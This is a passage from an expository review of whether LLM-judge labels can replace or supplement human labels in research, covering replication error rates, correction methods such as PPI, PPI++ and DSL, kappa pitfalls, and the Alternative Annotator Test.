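In the comparison that favoured human labels, researchers re-ran 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. The tasks ranged from detecting humour to classifying party manifestos. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression using human labels for all the texts and another using the judge's labels. They counted the result from the judge's labels as wrong if it led to a different conclusion from the human labels at the usual 5% significance threshold.

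Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed an effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The overall rate of wrong conclusions is the average of 26% and 36%, or 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, compared with 53% for random labels.

Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some judges scored 0.93 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but their labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the judges' labels produced a significant effect in nearly 70% of cases.

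All 18 models are now old, and larger models made fewer errors, so 31% may be too high for current ones. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, whose tests included GPT-5.5, still found that uncorrected labels reversed a difference between parties.

### What the human labels achieved without a judge

The researchers next gave each method between 25 and 1,000 human labels. The simplest method used human labels where they existed and the judge's labels everywhere else, with no correction. Its Type I error was 30–38%, far above the intended 5%. CDI brought Type I error down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially.

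Human labels alone controlled Type I error about as well as correction did and missed fewer effects. With 1,000 human labels and no judge, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall, a lower rate than with any method that used a judge. If Type I error was at its intended 5%, the analysis still missed or reversed about 35% of the real effects.

The ranking did not depend on the 5% threshold. When the researchers varied it from 0.0001 to 0.4, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest Type I error for any given share of missed or reversed effects. Adding labels from a strong LLM judge could lower the overall rate of wrong conclusions, but mainly when there were very few human labels.

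The paper also reports that correction raised Type II error by up to 60 percentage points, but this is relative to the uncorrected mixture of human and judge labels, not to human labels alone. Tests on the mixture miss few effects partly because they produce so many positive results, including false positives.

Most of the Type II error after correction comes from having few human labels. Suppose 40% of one party's tweets and 30% of the other's are uncivil. With 100 human labels, 50 from each party, a test at the 5% threshold would detect the gap 18% of the time. A judge that raised the effective sample size to 167 would increase this to 27%. With 1,000 human labels and no judge, the test would detect the gap 92% of the time.

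How the researchers chose texts for human labelling made little difference. Random selection did about as well as choosing texts on which the judge reported low confidence, or texts where a statistical model predicted errors. Using the human-labelled sample to pick the best judge for each hypothesis helped a little more, reducing wrong conclusions by about four points compared with using GPT-4o throughout.

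### Features of the design that favoured human labels

Many of the datasets were small, which limits how much a judge can add. The researchers included a dataset if people had labelled no more than 70% of it. With 1,000 human labels, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 could save at most 15% of the labels on a dataset of 1,599 texts and at most 36% on one of 10,000. No dataset had more than 10,000 texts, so the result may not hold for a dataset of a million.

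Rare categories probably hurt the corrections too. One task sorted survey answers into 48 categories, and the researchers turned tasks like this into yes/no questions about each category. An average category would contain about 2% of the texts, so 100 random labels would include only about two examples, and corrected regressions are unstable with so few. When DSL failed, the researchers tried other settings until it worked, and when CDI failed, they set λ to zero and used only the human labels.

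The choice of hypotheses may also have favored the human labels. About half the hypotheses used information that came with the datasets, such as an author's gender. Many of the others compared texts with and without a keyword, and the researchers chose some keywords because they produced the largest differences in the human labels. Some of those differences will be due to chance in those labels, and a sample of the same labels will tend to reproduce them.

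The reference conclusions are also uncertain. The researchers count a non-significant difference in human labels on 150 tweets as no effect, although 150 tweets may be too few to reveal one. Among the wrong conclusions, the human and judge coefficients were statistically distinguishable in only 58–66% of cases. In the rest, the two analyses fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but their coefficients did not clearly differ.

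The researchers checked this by replacing each yes/no reference conclusion with an estimated probability that the effect was real. The overall rate of wrong conclusions changed little, but more of them were Type I errors. For GPT-4o, the Type I rate rose from 19.7% to 31.3%, but the main results give the starting rate as 26.3%, so the exact size of the increase is unclear.

### A benchmark in which correction usually won

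Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, measured how close each method came to the true coefficients, not whether it reached the same verdict on significance. They used four datasets:

- **Product reviews:** whether an Amazon review is positive (11,914 texts).
- **News articles:** whether an article appeared in *The Guardian* or *The Sun* (10,000 texts).
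- **Biographies:** whether the subject is a man or a woman (10,000 texts).
- **German tweets:** whether a tweet is offensive (a balanced subset of 5,676 texts).

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each outcome, with four predictors such as text length and the number of capital letters. The judges were Phi-4, DeepSeek v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of the small language model BERT trained for the task. The researchers treated the coefficients from the full set of human labels as the truth. They then hid most of those labels and estimated the coefficients in three ways: from the remaining human labels alone, with PPI, and with DSL. They repeated each test 250 times. The smallest sample had 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable below that.

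Averaged over all datasets and judges, PPI had a smaller error than human labels alone at every sample size. DSL did better still at almost every size, but it lost its advantage once people had labelled nearly all the texts. A second experiment fixed the number of human labels at 200, 1,000 or 5,000 and increased the number of texts the judge labelled. Both corrections beat human labels alone in all three cases and generally improved as the judge labelled more texts.

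The average hides a failure on the news articles, where DSL was worse than both PPI and human labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out some numerical causes but found no explanation, though they suggest that DSL's weighting may be unstable on some data. Agreement between the judge and the human labels did not predict the failure, so a researcher could not have used it as a warning.

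Later work can omit this exception. *LUCID* (2026), which uses DSL to correct a language model's grades for reasoning steps, says the benchmark shows that DSL lowers error when human labels are few. This is true on average, but not for one of the four datasets.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark's error measure divides each error by the true coefficient, so one coefficient near zero can dominate the average. An error of 0.02 on a coefficient of 0.02 counts as 100%, while an error of 0.2 on a coefficient of 2 counts as 10%. Several of the predictors are also strongly correlated, such as the number of characters and the number of words, which makes their separate coefficients hard to estimate by any method.

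The BERT judge was trained on human-labelled texts. If the correction used the same labels, it would have underestimated the judge's errors. The other three judges needed no such training, but the main results average all four.

The paper describes plain PPI but used the default settings of ppi-python, which tune λ, so its results probably apply to PPI++. They agree with the theorem that PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone in large samples, a guarantee that plain PPI lacks.

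The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. In the benchmark, about half the texts fell into each category, and every test used at least 200 human labels. The 37-task replication often involved rare categories and used as few as 25 human labels. It also counted only changes in whether a result was statistically significant, and a modest reduction in error will often not change that.

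Both comparisons treat the human labels as correct. The replication removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and the newspaper and the subject's gender in the benchmark are recorded facts. The error rates are therefore probably lower than a researcher would get on harder material, such as tweets that some people find uncivil and others don't.

This assumption favours human labels and corrected estimates over the raw judge, but it does not clearly favour one over the other, because the labellers' mistakes affect both. In Chew and Williams's test on Wikipedia comments, one crowdworker's labels alone were as inaccurate as DSL with majority-vote labels, and only slightly better than the uncorrected classifier. A researcher with error-prone human labels needs better ones before choosing between the methods.

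### Why tuned PPI can lose with few labels

The PPI++ theorem applies only to large samples. With few human labels, an unstable estimate of λ can make PPI++ less precise than the human labels alone. Eyre and Madras's ridge penalty reduces this problem.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when PPI++ gives a more precise mean than human labels alone. For normally distributed scores and a very large number of judged items, the condition is:

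ρ² > 1 / (n − 2)

This applies when the team uses all n human labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate. With cross-fitting, the team splits the labels into two halves, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two results. This removes a small bias, but each λ then rests on half as many labels, and the condition becomes:

ρ² > 1 / (n/2 − 2)

The table gives the correlation between judge and human scores at which PPI++ breaks even.

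| Human labels | All labels used together | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In one of Arawjo's datasets, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.11 with conference acceptance decisions. By this rule, a team would need 85 human labels before that judge helped, or 170 with cross-fitting.

The number of items the judge scores barely affects the correlation required to break even. With 20 human labels, the required correlation is 0.24 if the judge scores an unlimited number of other items and 0.25 if it scores only 100.

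Correction loses little precision even when the judge is useless. Mani and colleagues show that if the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones, the variance with cross-fitting is n/(n − 2) times that of n human labels alone. This is equivalent to losing two human labels, whether the team has 20 or 1,000.

The gain from a good judge is also smaller than the large-sample formula predicts. Mani and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance with cross-fitting. It does not assume normally distributed scores, so it also works for pass/fail grades. The next table shows the effective sample sizes it gives for the two judges in the chatbot example, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers.

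| Human labels | Chatbot judge, large-sample formula | Chatbot judge, exact | Weaker judge, large-sample formula | Weaker judge, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| 50 | 81 | 70 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 161 | 150 | 106 | 103 |

With 20 labels, the chatbot judge adds the equivalent of three labels instead of 12. The weaker judge makes the estimate worse at 20 labels, has no net effect at about 50, and barely improves it at 100.

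The rule for normal data can underestimate how many labels PPI++ needs to beat human labels alone. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. Cross-fitted PPI++ needed 20 labels, compared with about eight under the rule. When the same labels were used both to set λ and to compute the estimate, PPI++ needed 10 labels instead of four.

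In a test on human preferences, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that PPI++ improved only marginally on human labels alone. The test combined 100 to 500 randomly drawn human-labelled comparisons with a language model's preferences on 1,000 or 2,000 others, and was repeated 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. The model's preferences correlated only weakly with the human ones. The paper reports a much larger improvement from a method that first identifies the comparisons on which the model is likely to agree with people, then relies on the model mainly for those.

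Estimating λ loses too little precision to explain most of the poor results for correction in the 37-task replication, at least for a simple average. The theorem also doesn't apply to DSL, which has no λ and guarantees valid intervals but not narrower ones. CDI tunes λ, but for a regression coefficient, which can depend on a few texts. Mani and colleagues say that their reasoning extends to regressions but that the exact loss of precision is harder to calculate. Rare categories, small datasets and weak judges are more likely causes of the poor results.

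### Why a narrower interval is not enough

Choosing between PPI++ and human labels alone by picking the narrower confidence interval is biased toward PPI++. Mani and colleagues prove that when the same labels set λ and produce the interval, the usual formula always gives PPI++ a smaller variance than human labels alone, even if its true variance is larger.

The formula starts with the variance of the human labels and subtracts a term based on the squared covariance between human and judge scores. Even if the true covariance is zero, the estimate from a small sample almost never is, so the formula almost always subtracts something. With 20 labels, normally distributed scores and a judge whose scores are unrelated to the human labels, the formula would give a variance about 5% lower on average than using human labels alone, while the true variance would be about 5% higher.

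The intervals can therefore be too narrow. On the protein data with 20 labels, PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone. Cross-fitting largely avoided this loss of coverage, but its estimates tended to be less accurate than ordinary PPI++ estimates. An effective sample size calculated from interval widths has the same bias, so a small reported gain from a few dozen labels may not be real.

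### Testing a correction on existing labels

A team with an archive of labelled items can measure the gain directly:

1. Treat the result from the whole archive as the truth.
2. Draw a random sample of the size the team plans to label, and hide the other human labels.
3. Compute the estimate and interval with and without the judge.
4. Repeat this many times, then compare the typical errors and the coverage.

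With 1,000 repetitions, each method's standard error would be accurate to within about 2%, which is enough to detect most useful gains. The archive should be several times larger than the planned sample. Otherwise the samples will resemble the "truth" because they contain most of it, and the judge's scores on the few remaining items will add little.

A team without an archive can use cross-fitting and enter a cautious value of ρ² into the exact formula. For pass/fail grades, the formula needs only the number of labels, how often the judge passes an answer, and how often humans agree with its passes and with its fails. Mani and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values. If human labels alone do better over much of the range, the team can leave the judge out or collect more labels first.

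If the correction uses stratified or targeted labelling, the human-only estimate in the comparison should use the same kind of sample.

Readers of a reported result should also ask how many judges and prompts the team tried. In the 37-task replication, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For 68% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false effect was still possible in 70% of cases.

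Correction limits how much a team can influence the result by choosing a judge, because the corrected estimate targets the same value whichever judge the team uses. But each judge gives a slightly different estimate, so picking the most favourable one still raises the Type I error rate. A team can avoid this by choosing the judge, prompt and correction before it sees the results, and by reporting the human-only estimate beside the corrected one.

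## Testing differences between groups, and findings that correction overturned

Researchers often use an LLM judge to find out whether groups differ, for example whether one writing tool leads to better essays than another. Arawjo describes a common procedure in published work. People score a small sample, and the researchers report how closely the judge's scores agree with the human ones. The researchers then run an ordinary significance test on the judge's scores for every item, treating them as human scores because agreement was high.

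The usual measure of agreement for pass/fail verdicts is Cohen's κ, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the chatbot example, the judge passed 80% of answers and the humans passed 71%. Two raters passing answers at random at those rates would agree on 62.6% of them (0.80 × 0.71 + 0.20 × 0.29). The actual agreement was 85%, so κ is (0.85 − 0.626)/(1 − 0.626), or 0.60. For ratings on a scale, quadratic-weighted κ penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Papers often cite a 1977 convention under which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement and higher values are "almost perfect".

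### Why agreement does not protect the test

Suppose two groups of students write equally good essays, and human scores have a standard deviation of one point. The judge's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge also adds 0.1 points to every essay from the first group, perhaps because those essays are longer. The weighted κ between the judge's scores and the human scores is about 0.89, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement.

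| Judged essays per group | Standard error of the difference | Bias in standard errors | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 400 | 0.079 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 98% |

Judging more essays does not reduce the bias, so with enough essays a false finding becomes almost certain. κ is the same in every row. It depends on the total disagreement between judge and humans, nearly all of which is random error in this example. Removing the bias would raise κ by only about 0.002.

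A judge with more random error would produce fewer false findings, because the extra noise increases the standard error and makes both the bias and any real difference harder to detect. If the random error had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, κ would fall to 0.47, and the chance of a false finding with 1,000 essays per group would fall from 52% to 24%.

Subtracting the measured bias is not enough either. Arawjo points out that an ordinary test would still treat all the adjusted scores as human scores and ignore the uncertainty in the measured bias. In this example, with 400 judged essays and 30 human labels per group, subtraction alone would raise the false-positive rate from 24% to 28%. PPI makes the same adjustment to the mean, but its standard error includes the uncertainty in the measured bias.

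### False positives at different levels of agreement

Arawjo simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error. On rating scales, the false positive rate peaked when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, and returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This happened whether agreement was measured by quadratic-weighted κ or by the intraclass correlation, although both penalise a judge that scores consistently too high or too low. On continuous scores, the false positive rate kept rising as the correlation between judge and humans increased.

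Cohen's κ was a better guide for pass/fail data than for rating scales, probably because a pass/fail judge can be biased only if it gets some verdicts wrong, and each wrong verdict lowers κ. Higher values did mean fewer false positives, but the false-positive rate was about 37% at a κ of 0.81. A judge with that κ can still be substantially biased. If half the items deserve to pass, it is wrong on about 9.5% of all items, close to the error rate that created a false 20-point gap between two parties' tweets in the regression example.

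The 37% depends on the biases that Arawjo simulated, so it doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. Arawjo asked some papers' authors for their data, but ethics constraints prevented them from sharing it.

### Nine corrected tests

Arawjo's evalstats applies PPI to nine standard tests. PPI works directly for t-tests and analyses of variance (ANOVA), which compare averages. Rank-based tests need an extra step because an item's rank depends on all the other items. For the Mann–Whitney test, Arawjo applies the PPI++ formula to the probability that a random item from one group outscores a random item from the other, counting ties as half.

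The table gives average results from simulations with continuous scores and rating scales. The last two columns show how often each test detected a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Test | False positives, raw judge | False positives, corrected | Detection, human labels alone | Detection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two separate groups* | | | | |
| Student's t | 15.3% | 4.7% | 17% | 44% |
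| Welch's t | 15.3% | 4.8% | 15% | 36% |
| Mann–Whitney | 15.4% | 4.9% | 17% | 38% |
| *Two conditions, same items* | | | | |
| Paired t | 15.4% | 5.3% | 23% | 48% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 15% | 33% |
| *Three or more separate groups* | | | | |
| ANOVA | 15.4% | 5.3% | 36% | 93% |
| Kruskal–Wallis | 15.6% | 5.2% | 42% | 89% |
| *Three or more conditions, same items* | | | | |
| Repeated-measures ANOVA | 15.7% | 4.8% | 39% | 82% |
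| Friedman | 17.2% | 5.1% | 36% | 51% |

After correction, each test's false-positive rate was 10% to 12.5% in its worst setting. Much of that excess is probably due to chance. Arawjo ran 200 trials in each of 2,046 settings, so even a perfect test would probably reach about 11% in one of them.

The gains in detection depend on a good judge. For the paired t-test, raising detection from 23% to 48% with human labels alone would take about 2.4 times as many labels. Matching that with PPI requires a ρ² of at least 0.58. The gains were smaller in a separate check of the whole package, which compared three conditions and corrected for multiple comparisons. On average, PPI detected real effects about 9 percentage points more often than human labels alone, and at best 14 points more often.

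Arawjo also tested the nine corrections on real judge scores. Tests on the raw scores gave false positives 57–97% of the time, and the corrected tests did so 4–6% of the time. But the raw rates are far higher than most researchers would face, because Arawjo used a different LLM to judge each group. A researcher would normally use the same judge for every group, and any bias common to all groups would cancel.

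For pass/fail data, Arawjo has validated only Welch's test and the paired t-test.

### A false difference between essay topics

Arawjo's main demonstration uses 860 real essays by students in the US who were learning English. The essays covered four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology and positive attitudes. Two trained raters scored every essay from 1 to 5, so the human result is known. Arawjo chose these topics because their average human scores were nearly equal, between 3.06 and 3.15. A test on all the human scores found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

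Arawjo then analysed the essays as a careful researcher might if they could not afford to have people score them all. Six LLMs from different providers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The prompts included examples from other topics that human experts had rated. The human-labelled sample was 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. Quadratic-weighted κ was 0.66, or "substantial" agreement.

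The Kruskal–Wallis test on the raw judge scores gave a p-value of 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly, with distance learning 0.17 points below positive attitudes. The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31, and no pair differed significantly.

The false finding came from small biases that varied by topic. The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the trained raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower. These two biases differ by more than twice the largest true difference between any two topics.

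To check that this was not a lucky sample, Arawjo redrew the 120 labelled essays 300 times. Median κ was 0.63, so the judges would usually have looked trustworthy. The uncorrected result was wrong every time, because it doesn't depend on which essays people label. With correction, 3.7% of the redraws gave a false finding, counting only those where both the overall test and at least one pairwise comparison were significant. The human labels alone gave the same rate.

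The case is good evidence against testing raw judge scores, but it gives no reason to prefer correction to human labels alone. Any advantage would have to come from detecting real differences more often. The correction raised the effective sample size from 30 to 47 essays per topic, which would increase the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two topics from about 21% to 31%. It would still miss most such differences, so a corrected result of "no difference" would be weak evidence without the full human scores to confirm it.

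We also can't infer from one case how often such errors occur, especially because Arawjo picked topics with almost no true difference. The replication that tested 2,361 hypotheses is better evidence of their frequency.

### A real improvement that the judge hid

A judge's bias can also cancel out a real difference. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data for a scenario in which a student adds about two dozen style rules to an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews. An LLM judge scores the feedback out of 25 for 60 sessions, with and without the rules. The rules make the feedback better but shorter, and the judge tends to give longer text higher scores.

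| Method | Gain from the style rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the simulation | 1.5 | – |
| Raw judge | −0.08 | −1.15 to 0.98 |
| PPI with 15 labelled sessions | 1.43 | 0.53 to 2.32 |

The raw scores appear tied, so the student might have dropped a useful feature. The judge's error was hard to notice because its scores agreed closely with the human scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. The student could correct the error without knowing that length caused it, because the labelled sessions measured the error whatever its cause.

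Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times. The average gain was 0.24 points with the raw judge and 1.46 with the correction. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the runs.

The corrected interval is narrower than the raw one, although it depends on only 15 labelled sessions. The gain must therefore have varied less from session to session in the human scores than in the judge's. The human labels alone might also have been enough to detect the improvement, but Arawjo does not report that result.

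### The case for using a validated judge directly

Researchers who hire a trained person to label 5,000 texts usually analyse the labels without correcting them, even though that person has biases too. By the same standard, an LLM judge that labels as well as the person they would have hired should need no correction.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to check whether a judge meets this standard. If it passes, they say, researchers can "confidently rely" on its labels. The test has four steps:

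1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. A significance test checks whether the judge does at least as well as that person, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers.
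4. The researcher repeats this for each person and adjusts for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge agrees better with the other experts on 8 of 100 items, the expert being tested agrees better on 15, and they tie on 77. The judge does at least as well on 85 items and the expert on 92. The seven-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance (p ≈ 0.004), so the judge succeeds against this expert.

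This comparison avoids a weakness of fixed κ thresholds. On a hard task, people may agree with each other only moderately, and even a good human labeller may reach a κ of no more than 0.6.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed. Results varied even within one dataset of skin-lesion images, where every LLM passed for colour-related features but struggled with shape-related ones. In *AltRA-Test*, which adapts the method for items with different annotators, newer judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 with each judge's best prompt.

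Passing the test seems to identify accurate labellers. On one *AltRA-Test* dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### Whether passing protects a later comparison

Calderon and colleagues treat statistical correction as a separate question from whether a judge can replace people. Their test pools all items, so it cannot show whether the judge's errors differ between the groups a researcher later compares.

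In the earlier example, a judge could pass the test and still overrate one chatbot by 30 points. Suppose the 100 items are 50 answers from each of two chatbots, graded by three experts. Each expert disagrees with the other two on a different set of 8 answers, and the judge agrees with the majority on all 24. But the judge also passes 15 answers that all three experts failed, all from the first chatbot. This puts the judge seven points behind each expert, which is close enough to pass.

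Such an extreme pattern would be easy to spot, but 100 items are too few to reveal a small bias. In the student essay example, the judge favoured one group by 0.1 points. If the researcher estimated that bias directly from 50 essays per group, the standard error would be 0.1 points, as large as the bias. Yet the same bias made a false finding almost certain with 4,000 judged essays per group.

A judge can also pass even if it can't tell good items from bad. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only LLM that gave the top score about as often, and the only one that clearly passed on this criterion. Across all four criteria in that dataset, the correlation between its scores and the human scores was only 0.12. A judge that gives nearly everything the top score will agree with people on most items but will hide real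 differences between groups. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items when labels are this unbalanced.

They also recommend testing each domain separately. Testing each group in a comparison separately would catch some failures, but a judge could pass in both groups while erring in opposite directions. Pooling annotators can also hide differences between them. In *AltRA-Test*, four judges passed on a set of chatbot safety ratings when the test combined all the annotators. When the test was run separately for each of 13 demographic groups of annotators, only one judge passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

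A researcher can use the same human labels to test the judge and to correct it. If three people each label the same 100 items, their average or majority vote on each item can serve as the human score for PPI. This works only if the items are a random sample from each group and the labels were not used to choose the judge or its prompt.
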